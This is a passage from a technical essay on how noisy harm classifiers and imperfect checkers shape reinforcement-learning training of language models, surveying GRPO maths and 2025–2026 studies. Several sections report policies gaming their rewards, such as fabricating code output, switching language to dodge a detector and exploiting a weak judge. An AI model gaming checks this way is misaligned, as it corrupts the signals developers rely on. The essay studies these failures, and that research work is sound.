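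Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing KL with the χ² divergence, which more heavily penalizes outputs that become many times more probable. That should help against disguised harm and judges that give some outputs extra reward. It would do little about false alarms, which make the wrongly flagged outputs less probable. Eliminating a topic that makes up 0.1% of outputs adds about 0.001 to either divergence.

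Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large training runs that work without one, and argues that correcting the reward is a more direct remedy than limiting how far the policy moves under a wrong reward. Without the penalty, k is effectively infinite. If the harm flag were the only reward, every policy that never draws a flag would be equally good, including one that refuses everything and one that has only given up a harmless style. Which of these policies training produced would depend on the path it took.

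## How do training updates behave when almost every output passes?

The formula for the best policy describes where training would end, but the path there depends on updates computed from samples of outputs. When harm is rare, each sample contains very few harmful outputs.

In the running example, 0.1% of outputs are harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. A batch of 1,024 outputs averages about one harmful output and ten false alarms. About four batches in ten contain no flagged harmful output, so in those updates the harm penalty applies only to harmless outputs.

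### Single updates and long runs

The damage from false alarms depends on whether they push the policy in the same direction across batches. Suppose each flagged output moves the parameters by one unit. True flags all push in the same direction, away from harm, so at about 0.9 per batch they add up to about 0.9n units over n batches. Random false alarms push in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. Ten per batch leave a net push of about √10, or 3.2 units, after one batch and only about 3.2√n units after n batches.

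In a single update, the noise is therefore more than three times as large as the harm signal. The signal equals the noise after about 12 batches and is ten times as large after 1,200. At a harm rate of 0.01%, the signal would need about 1,200 batches to equal the noise, because the number of batches needed grows as 1/p².

This sketch overstates how well the classifier guides training. Harmful outputs don't all push the model in the same direction, since a slur has little in common with instructions for making a poison. Systematic false alarms also don't cancel out. If the ten false alarms in every batch share a style, their pushes add up just as the true flags' do and outweigh them eleven to one, however long training runs.

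### One flag among eight

Group normalization changes these weights. Suppose the policy writes eight outputs for a prompt, a flag lowers an output's reward by λ, and nothing else affects the reward. If the classifier flags one output, the mean reward is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8. The normalized reward, called the advantage, multiplies each output's gradient. It is −√7, or about −2.65, for the flagged output and 1/√7, or about +0.38, for each of the others. In a group of G outputs with one flagged output, the advantages are −√(G − 1) and +1/√(G − 1).

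The penalty λ cancels out, so doubling it would change nothing. It matters only if the reward has other parts, such as a helpfulness score, and even then, raising λ has little effect once it is much larger than the spread in helpfulness.

If flags are independent, about 8% of groups, or 11 of the 128 in the batch, contain at least one. In the other groups, all the rewards are equal, so all the advantages are zero. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) studies this problem for questions a model always answers correctly. Only the 11 groups with flags provide a harm signal, and in about ten of them every flag is a false alarm.

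If the reward includes a helpfulness score, unflagged groups still train the policy, but only on helpfulness. *EFRame* (2025) warns that when the main reward is the same throughout a group, normalization amplifies any small remaining differences, such as those in length, and these then determine the update.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that normalization also gives every mixed group the same total weight, measured as the sum of squared advantages, whatever caused the disagreement. On a prompt that often elicits harm, the classifier could correctly flag four of eight outputs, and each flagged output would get an advantage of −1. A lone false alarm among eight outputs on a harmless prompt gets −2.65. This gap grows with group size. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports that the odd one out in a group of 16 gets an advantage of magnitude 3.87, and that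 GRPO's clipping rule, which is meant to keep updates small, does not limit it.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains how two variants of GRPO treat the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A lone flag then gets −0.875λ and each of four flags gets −0.5λ, so the ratio between the two penalties falls from 2.65 to 1.75. DAPO keeps the division but trains only on mixed groups. In the example, it would have to sample about 12 groups for each one it kept. Each update then contains more flags, but the ratio of false alarms to true flags stays at eleven to one. The Qwen team also removed prompts on which its guard model's verdicts were uniform.

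Some evidence suggests that the division hurts training when rewards are noisy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a prompt's normalized gradient is higher when its rewards vary less. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results with graded, noisy rewards and made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. Harm flags fall between these cases because they are two-valued but noisy. In the example, the difference between harmful and harmless outputs accounts for only 7% of the variance in the flag, and classifier error accounts for the rest.

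### Which false alarms cancel

Subtracting the group mean removes any error that all outputs to a prompt share. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that, with a noisy judge, the error left in each output's score is its own error minus the group's average error. If the classifier flags all eight answers to a question about medication doses, all eight advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. But if it flags only one answer because of its wording, that answer gets the full advantage of −2.65.

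False alarms caused by the prompt's topic are therefore less dangerous than those caused by how the policy answers. If half the false alarms in the example fell on prompts where every output draws a flag, they would not affect the update, and the ratio of false alarms to true flags would fall from eleven to one to between five and six to one.

The cancellation fails once some of the policy's outputs can avoid a flag. On the earlier medical question, only refusals do, and they make up 2% of outputs. About 15% of groups of eight contain a refusal, nearly always just one. The lone refusal then gets an advantage of +2.65, while the seven answers get −0.38 each.

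### Which way the policy drifts

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) average over the sampling noise to calculate where GRPO takes the policy. They group the possible outputs to a prompt into a few recurring types, some good and some bad, and track p, the total probability of the bad ones. They study verifiable rewards, so their "false negative" is a false alarm here and their "false positive" is a missed harm. Youden's J is the same under either naming.

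With one good type and one bad type, the result is

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. The ratio J/σ is the average gap in advantage between a harmless and a harmful output. The factor p(1 − p) comes in twice. It comes in once because the policy learns only from samples that contain both kinds of output, and again because a probability near zero barely moves when the parameters change.

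Everything else on the right-hand side is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the harm rate rises or falls. If J is positive, the harm rate falls toward zero. If J is zero, there is no drift, and if J is negative, harmful outputs come to dominate. J does not depend on how common harm is, so the example classifier still has a J of 0.89 even when only 8.3% of its flags are correct. The theory therefore predicts that the policy will slowly learn to avoid harmful outputs.

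For small p the equation becomes

dp/dt ≈ −ηJp² / √(f(1 − f)),

and the time needed to halve the harm rate is √(f(1 − f)) / (ηJp), which is proportional to 1/p. The table gives halving times calculated from the full equation. The unit is the time a perfect classifier would take to bring the harm rate from 10% to 5%.

| Harm rate falls from | Example classifier | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
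| 10% to 5% | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 39 | 9 |
| 0.01% to 0.005% | 380 | 28 |

Rad and colleagues sum up their result as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning without changing where it ends. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps, but their equation gives a much larger slowdown when harm is rare. Despite its high J, the example classifier takes about four times as long as a perfect one in the third row and 13 times as long in the fourth. The speed relative to a perfect classifier is J√(p(1 − p))/σ, which equals the correlation between flag and harm. That correlation falls along with precision as harm becomes rarer, so in this theory precision affects only the speed of learning.

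The equation uses the standard deviation over all possible outputs, which is about 0.10λ in the example. In a group of eight with one flag, the standard deviation is 0.33λ, so small groups amplify rare flags less than the equation implies. Averaging over groups of eight gives an advantage gap of about 2.3 instead of 8.6, and the harm rate falls nearly four times more slowly. With a perfect classifier, the gap shrinks even more, from 32 to 2.6, so the harm rate falls only about 14% faster on average than with the flawed one, though with far less noise in each update.

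The equation also assumes that errors are random, with rates that stay constant within a prompt, and that steps are small and each uses fresh outputs from the current policy. It treats each prompt alone, but a real network that learns to avoid insults on one prompt will probably avoid them on others, which should make the harm rate fall faster. The p² also depends on the type of update. If each step instead maximized the average advantage minus a KL penalty toward the current policy, one factor of p(1 − p) would disappear, and halving the harm rate would take about the same time at any low rate. Practical optimizers don't exactly match either type of update.

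Even without classifier errors, training changes the balance among harmless types of output. As harmful outputs become less likely, the harmless types do not gain probability in proportion to their size, and in the long run the type that was most common at the start displaces the rest. When groups are small, types can also be lost by chance, which Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift, where a rare variant can die out by luck. Once the policy stops producing a rare harmless style, no reward can bring it back, because training only reinforces what the policy writes.

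To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using groups of eight, no KL penalty and correctness labels flipped at random. The model initially solved about 12.8% of held-out problems. After 1,410 steps, it solved an average over five runs of 20.8% with clean rewards, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1. This fits the theory's prediction that learning changes direction at J = 0. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether noisy runs would eventually catch up with clean ones. Other experiments contradict predictions based on J alone.

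The test is also weak evidence about rare harm, because most of the policy's programs were wrong throughout. At J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when the checker rejected 70% of correct programs and 14.6% when it accepted 70% of wrong ones. Rejecting a correct program corresponds to a false alarm from a harm classifier, so false alarms were the milder error in this test. The equation predicts that they are the worse error when bad outputs are rare, because the harm rate eventually falls as 1/t² without any false alarms and only as 1/t with them.

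### Errors on outputs the policy seldom writes

Another argument for tolerating false alarms is that they involve little probability. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by how they affect the growth of the true reward. One benign type is a wrong reward for an output that the policy rarely produces.

They prove this by comparing two training runs from the same starting policy, one with the true reward and one with a flawed reward that differs only on a set of outputs Z. In a softmax policy, an output's contribution to the gradient scales with its own probability. If Z starts out improbable, it stays improbable for a while and hardly affects either run. More exactly, the two policies stay within a total variation distance ε (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) up to time T if the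 initial probability of Z is at most

2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest reward error and B is the length of the longest vector that describes an output.

False alarms make up only 1% of outputs in the example, so the theorem guarantees that they do little damage for some time. But it also guarantees that the harm penalty does little good during that time. The rewards for a run that penalizes harm perfectly and a run that ignores it differ on only 0.1% of outputs, so the two policies are guaranteed to stay close for even longer.

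The guarantee also holds only for a short time. With B = 1, Δ = 1 and ε = 1%, it covers the false alarms up to T = 0.07 and the harmful outputs up to T = 0.3. Each additional unit of time requires Z to be about 22,000 times less probable. By T = 0.07, a policy with these settings could hardly have moved in any direction. A distance of 1% still allows a harmless topic that makes up 1% of outputs to disappear. The proof also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network.

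A second type of benign error seems to fit false alarms better. An output that wrongly gets less than the average reward generally won't gain probability, so the error usually doesn't slow the growth of true reward. But Shang and colleagues exclude outputs that deserve the maximum reward, and if only harmlessness counts, every false alarm is such an output. The average true reward may still rise, since other harmless outputs can replace the flagged ones, but the policy loses variety, which that average doesn't measure.

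Reward errors can help when they give mediocre outputs low rewards. Policy gradients favor outputs that are already likely, so a common mediocre answer can gain probability and delay progress toward a better, rarer one for an arbitrarily long time. A false alarm on the mediocre answer would help. This also suggests that safety training could stall on refusals, which are often likely outputs of middling quality and draw no flags.

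Shang and colleagues also tested whether their categories predict which reward models train better language models, using four language models and 13 reward models. Ignoring errors on outputs with below-average rewards usually improved the predictions, but discounting errors on improbable outputs did not consistently help. Even the better measures had correlations below 0.4 with the actual gains.

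### What a policy learns from pure noise

Training on random rewards can improve a model, even though the average drift is zero at J = 0 and the policy should wander without getting better or worse on average. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo (open models from the Allen Institute for AI) mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse.

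Much of the Qwen gain came from writing Python code in more solutions. Before training, 65% of the model's solutions contained code, which it could not run, and those solutions were right more often than the rest. Training on random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, raised the share to 95.6%. This increased a habit that was already common and happened to be useful for this model.

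Clipping could explain this. GRPO often takes several gradient steps on one batch. To limit the change, clipping stops these steps from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, in the direction of the push. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can't reach its limit, which would be 108%. Upward pushes therefore stop early for rare tokens and continue for common ones, so common habits could grow even if the rewards are random. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, they saw no robust improvement in 650 steps, though individual runs rose or fell by chance. They first left the exact mechanism open but present clipping as the explanation in their February 2026 revision.

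Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also trace the effect to the algorithm. With random rewards, two methods that follow the true policy gradient more closely than GRPO left accuracy unchanged, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted toward whichever one it was more likely to pick at the start.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject the clipping explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the main part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. But unclipped runs vary so much from seed to seed that a handful of them can't show whether the clipping explanation is right.

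Studies agree more about entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Chen and colleagues found that under random rewards entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of the two clipping limits. The upper limit, which stops increases in a token's probability, lowers entropy, and the lower limit, which stops decreases, raises it. With both set at 20%, the upper limit has the larger effect, and random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. This result depends on the model's probabilities before training. Entropy stayed roughly constant in a network with random initial weights, whereas a Qwen model already gave its most likely token a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions.

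Chen and colleagues argue that greater predictability improves accuracy when the policy already favors correct answers and can reduce it when the policy favors wrong ones. On a harder set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated with little improvement, while two stronger models improved.

Some researchers attribute the Qwen result to memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 had already seen popular test problems, and finds that on newly generated arithmetic only accurate rewards brought steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which assumes part of what its tests are meant to show. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the baselines, arguing that a real gain in reasoning should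 at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt can achieve.

Memory can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on synthetic problems with OLMo-2, a model that had not benefited in Shao and colleagues' experiments. They compared a version from the end of its main training with one from slightly later, after training on more selective data had begun. Both versions were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. On answers written by the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. The later version's best run used answers from the earlier one and rose from 13.5% to 80%, but its average gain on those answers was only 4.5 points. The effect of noise on a policy therefore depends heavily on the policy's existing tendencies.

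A falling harm rate during harm training may therefore not come from the information in the flags. If noise makes a 99.9% harmless policy more predictable, the policy will probably concentrate further on harmless text, so its harm rate could fall even if the classifier flagged at random. It would also stop producing some of its less common styles, including ones the classifier had never flagged.

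It is unclear how strong this effect would be with rare flags. Shao and colleagues tried a reward that only one answer in a thousand received, and accuracy still rose eventually. But a rare reward strongly promotes one output, whereas a rare flag strongly suppresses one and slightly promotes the rest. In their analysis of random rewards, Park and colleagues assume that advantages are symmetric about zero, but with one flag in eight they are −2.65 for the flagged output and +0.38 for each of the others. It is also unclear which of the two clipping limits would prevail in that case.

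## Do random and systematic errors have different effects?

Coin-toss rewards are an extreme case, since a usable harm classifier does much better than chance. For such a classifier, the earlier calculations suggest that the pattern of errors matters more than their number, because random false alarms mostly cancel out while systematic ones add up. Relevant research includes long-standing statistical work on classifiers that learn from mislabeled data and experiments from 2026 in which several groups trained language models on rewards with known errors.

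### Errors that depend only on the true label

Suppose a developer trains a new classifier on another classifier's flags, mistakes included. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied the case where the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, as it does with random error. In the terms used here, the chance that a text x draws a flag is

P(flag | x) = f + (s − f) × P(harmful | x).

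When s exceeds f, the flag rate rises linearly with the probability of harm, so it ranks all texts correctly and only the threshold changes. With the example classifier (s = 90%, f = 1%), a text has a 50% chance of being flagged when its probability of being harmful is 55%.

The developer can also correct the labels. If each flag counts as (1 − f)/(s − f), or 1.11, and each missing flag as −f/(s − f), or −0.01, the average is exactly 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones. Natarajan and colleagues prove the same for any bounded loss function. Their guarantee holds if the two error rates sum to less than 1, meaning Youden's J is positive, and it weakens in proportion to 1/J. On one synthetic data set, their methods were over 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels wrong. The correction doesn't depend on precision, so in principle it works even if 92% of flags are false alarms.

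### Errors that depend on the text

Real error rates vary with the text, as they did for the screening service that Tuzhykov tested. The formula then becomes

P(flag | x) = f(x) + (s(x) − f(x)) × P(harmful | x),

and the flags alone cannot separate the three unknowns on the right. If some kind of text draws flags 6% of the time, it could be entirely harmless with a false-alarm rate of 6%. It could also be 5.6% harmful, with the usual detection rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 1%. Both explanations predict the same flags, however many texts the developer collects.

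*Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) notes that such error rates generally cannot be identified without a further assumption. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) propose assuming that similar inputs have similar error rates. A harm classifier that reacts to single keywords would violate this assumption, because adding one word would change the error rate abruptly.

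Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, calculate how much error this can add. They define signal strength at each input by comparing how strongly the noisy and the true labels favor the correct class. It is zero where the noisy labels favor the wrong class. If a share ε of inputs may have little or no signal, in the worst case any learner that sees only noisy labels has an error rate at least ε/2 higher than the best possible two-class classifier. More data does not reduce this lower limit. With ε = 2%, it is 1% of all texts, ten times the harm rate in the running example. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) also finds a lower limit proportional to the noise level. Both papers conclude that ignoring the noise is close to the best a learner can do without outside information.

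Some text-dependent errors do no harm to a classifier. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) considers errors whose probability can vary by input but is the same for both classes and always below one half. A text is then more likely than not to be flagged exactly when it is more likely than not to be harmful. But this holds only at a threshold of one half. To find texts with at least a 10% chance of being harmful, the developer would have to look for a flag rate of at least 10.8% where labels are wrong 1% of the time, and at least 18% where they are wrong 10% of the time.

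Systematic errors affect a policy more than a classifier. Suppose two kinds of harmless text have false-alarm rates of 1% and 6%. A classifier trained on the flags would correctly call both harmless. But a policy's average penalty is six times as large for writing the second kind, so training moves it toward the first.

### Random errors in code rewards

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested random errors by corrupting the unit tests that score short Python programs. They used MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), with 374 training problems and three tests for each. The policy wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. They used no KL penalty. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to swap passes and failures on every test for all 16 programs.

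Clean training raised the average score of Qwen3 8B on 90 validation problems from 0.487 to 0.890. The table shows how far the noisy runs ended from that result.

| Groups inverted | Difference from clean training (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

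The observed loss stays within one point up to 20% noise, but the intervals include losses of about three or four points. They also reflect only variation between training runs, not the choice of 90 problems. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting. Programs outside a proper code block got a penalty that the noise did not affect, and early answers often ran out of space before finishing.

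Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage but doesn't change its size. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average update before clipping keeps the correct direction but is 60% as large as it would be without errors. Errors on single programs change the ranking within the group and appear to do more damage. The next table gives final scores when each test result had a 10% chance of inversion.

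| What each random inversion covers | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests, all 16 programs | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, all 16 programs | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The contrast should be sharper for harm flags. When harm is rare, nearly every group is entirely harmless, so normalization completely cancels an error shared by the whole group but magnifies an isolated one. The good results with shared errors are therefore weak evidence about isolated false alarms. The last two rows of the table are closer to isolated false alarms, and even there the losses were only two to five points.

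Plesner and colleagues also tried different rates for rejecting correct results and accepting wrong ones, again with decisions that covered the whole group. This setup can't show which error is worse, because either error alone makes all the rewards in a group equal, so swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of advantages essentially unchanged.

Two other runs replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best validation score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.704, and validation scores later fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted many wrong ones. Each judge was used in only one run, and the two differ in more than their error rates. Still, the decline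 under the smaller judge looks like the result of a policy learning to exploit the judge's recurring mistakes.

### When the checker rejects correct answers

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimal numbers, a task with exact answers and an unlimited supply of new problems. They deliberately gave the checker simple, recurring faults, such as rejecting correct answers in a certain format or accepting any answer that contained a certain word. The table shows the percentage of answers that an error-free checker marked correct after training. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

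| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with a displayed equation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without a displayed equation | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
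| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Rejected correct answers correspond to a harm classifier's false alarms. Egashira and colleagues conclude that these rejections mainly delay learning, whether they are random or systematic, although two of the OLMo runs were still 9 and 13 points behind at the end. Rejecting correct answers that contained displayed equations hurt OLMo's learning far less than rejecting half of all correct answers at random. A policy can't avoid random rejections, but once it stops writing displayed equations, the checker makes no more mistakes.

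That result is reassuring about accuracy, but systematic errors can also change how a model answers. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. At first almost no answer earned a reward. Qwen then switched to Chinese, and its accuracy recovered after a delay. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misjudge the text. Someone tracking only accuracy would see a slow but successful run and miss both changes. A harm classifier that flags frank medical vocabulary could likewise make a policy's answers vaguer without making them any safer.

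However, the push toward Chinese was much stronger than a typical harm penalty. Nearly every correct answer lost its entire reward, whereas the example classifier flags 1% of harmless outputs. A KL penalty would also resist such a switch. If the reference policy wrote Chinese 0.1% of the time and the classifier flagged everything else, the best policy would write Chinese only 2% of the time at k = 3, but 96% of the time at k = 10.

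In another respect, the arithmetic task understates the problem. Both models initially got about four in five answers wrong, so once they had avoided the fault, they could still learn a lot from correct rewards. A policy with a harm rate of 0.1% has almost nothing left to learn about harm, so training might mostly teach it to avoid the classifier's triggers.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

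Accepted wrong answers correspond to missed harm, and they did the most damage in these experiments. Random acceptance lowered scores by a few points, while systematic acceptance made training either plateau well below the clean result or collapse. A checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all outputs then earned the full reward, so the reward did little to improve the policy.

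Rewarding "Certainly" and rewarding "python" had different effects because of the habits that go with each word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly solved the problem properly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code, which they couldn't run, and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measured this with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would get from an error-free checker. A positive value means that such outputs are better than average. The team then ran 51 more training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger, and four of them showed the pattern.

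| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with correct answers spread and cause a plateau. Phrases associated with wrong answers cause collapse if they are common at the start. If they are rare, they tend to disappear, because correct answers earn the same reward and spread faster. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the fault involving that word had no effect on it.

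The overall error rate predicts these outcomes poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Errors also did less damage when they were less consistent. When "python" got a wrong answer rewarded only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. By analogy, a harm classifier might keep a disguise from spreading by catching only half of the harmful outputs that use it.

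Length was a harder trigger to exploit. In one set of runs, the checker accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range. The share of wrong answers it accepted mostly stayed below 30%, and these errors only delayed training. With some wider ranges, that share rose to about 50% and the runs came closer to a plateau. The worst ranges were near 300 tokens, about the length that the models' answers reached under clean training anyway. These runs tested only the acceptance of wrong answers, so they don't show how a policy would respond if long harmless answers were falsely flagged.

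The patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. They apply less well to harm penalties because the incentives differ. In the arithmetic task, a wrong answer with the trigger earned 1 and an ordinary wrong answer earned 0. With a harm penalty, a harmful output that the classifier misses earns no more than an ordinary harmless one. Training therefore doesn't push the policy toward missed harmful outputs unless a helpfulness score favors them or the classifier flags nearly every other answer to the prompt.

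### Errors in real tests

Planted triggers are easy for a policy to exploit because one word works on every problem. Faults in real checkers may be harder to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two sets of tests for the same MBPP problems. The original set has about three tests per problem and accepts some wrong programs. The "hardened" set has about 105 other tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems for 400 steps with each set, using five random seeds and no KL penalty.

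The leaky tests accept the same wrong program every time, so their errors are systematic and correspond to missed harm. About 15% of the programs they rewarded failed the hardened tests. A manual and automated audit found that roughly half of these programs were wrong, while most of the others failed because of defects in the hardened tests or similar causes. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. On held-out problems, though, the model trained on hardened tests was only 0.20 points better than the one trained on leaky tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap of up to 1.5 points would count as minor.

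The policy did not learn to exploit the leaks. The share of rewarded programs that failed the hardened tests was about the same at the end of training as at the beginning, and it did not detectably grow when two other small models were trained for twice as many steps. The models also wrote these wrong programs before training. Zhang sampled the untrained models on problems with persistent leaks, and in 9 of 11 cases the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among their wrongly accepted samples as among those of the trained models.

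The leaks probably differed in effect from the planted triggers because each leak was specific to one problem. In the largest group of truly wrong programs, all 55 differed from one another, and a search found no shared trick. A policy may likewise keep writing harmful outputs at about the old rate if the classifier misses only scattered ones with nothing in common, but it would have a pattern to learn if the classifier missed everything in a certain language or fictional frame. Zhang's evidence for the milder case, where misses are scattered, comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks, and it cannot rule out gaps of less than about a point.

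### Why studies of noise disagree

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reject the idea that such training tolerates noise well. As part of their case, they discuss an experiment by Shao and colleagues, separate from the coin-toss one, that rewarded a model for matching answers that were supposedly all wrong. On MATH-500, the model came within 5% of one trained on clean data. Zhu and Kang rechecked the answers and found that at least 16% were correct.

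After removing those, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the model trained on clean data, about the same as a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. The average drop in score across their tests grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%. None of the five modified training algorithms they tried made up for the noise.

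The two sides' raw results are closer than their titles suggest. At 10% noise, Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points lies inside the interval that Plesner and colleagues report. But relative to what clean rewards added, Zhu and Kang's kind of noise seems to have been more damaging. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains a lot from any reward that encourages a proper format, so rewarding correct answers added only about 10 points in their experiment, and the noise removed about 15% of that gain. In the code experiment, clean rewards added about 40 points, and 10% noise removed 0.6 points, or 1.5%. The comparison is rough because some of those 40 points also came from formatting.

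This is because Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors at each encounter, so a problem that got inverted rewards once would usually get correct ones the next time. A wrong reference answer, however, stays wrong every time the question comes up. The checker rejects every correct solution and accepts one particular mistake, so J is negative for that question and, by Rad and colleagues' theory, training favors the mistake. The wrong answers also came from the model's own earlier attempts, which made them easy to reproduce. The model's average reward was 149% higher on the wrong answers than on the right ones.

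Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from a data set that pairs questions with database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the uncorrected examples than on the corrected version. This is the best evidence here that errors also harm large models, though an error rate of 62% is very high.

A harm classifier could have the same fault on a narrow set of prompts. Suppose it flags careful answers about overdoses because they name dangerous amounts, and passes vague answers that omit the danger. J would then be negative on those prompts, and training would favor the worse answers. If these were 1% of all prompts, the classifier's average J could still be close to 0.89. Random errors with the same average rates would do much less harm, so a developer who tested noise tolerance with random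 flips would get a misleadingly good result.

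## Which styles, topics and lengths confuse harm classifiers?

Most of the errors that researchers have measured in harm classifiers are systematic. A classifier that wrongly flags a text once will usually flag it again, and its false-alarm rate can be many times higher on one kind of harmless text than on another. Technical chemistry, swearing, neutral mentions of minority groups and African American English all draw extra flags. Style also matters, but the same habit may worsen a text's score on one classifier and improve it on another. Greater length can also either raise or lower the chance of a flag.

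Errors tied to wording, tone or length are more dangerous in training than errors tied to a prompt's topic, because group normalization cancels much of the topic error.

### How much of the error is random

Measured verdicts are much more stable than they would be if false alarms were random. With a random false-alarm rate of 1%, a second run on a wrongly flagged text would clear it 99 times out of 100. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a range of language-model judges to score the same set of replies, half harmful and half refusals, three times. Between 0.3% and 4.8% of replies got inconsistent verdicts, depending on the judge.

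False-alarm rates on public test sets are usually much higher than this. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) took about 200 texts, half of them harmful, from each of seven safety test sets and asked a range of models whether to flag each text. The table shows average error rates for some of the models, with Youden's J calculated from the two rates.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Missed harm | Youden's J |
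|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 0.69 |
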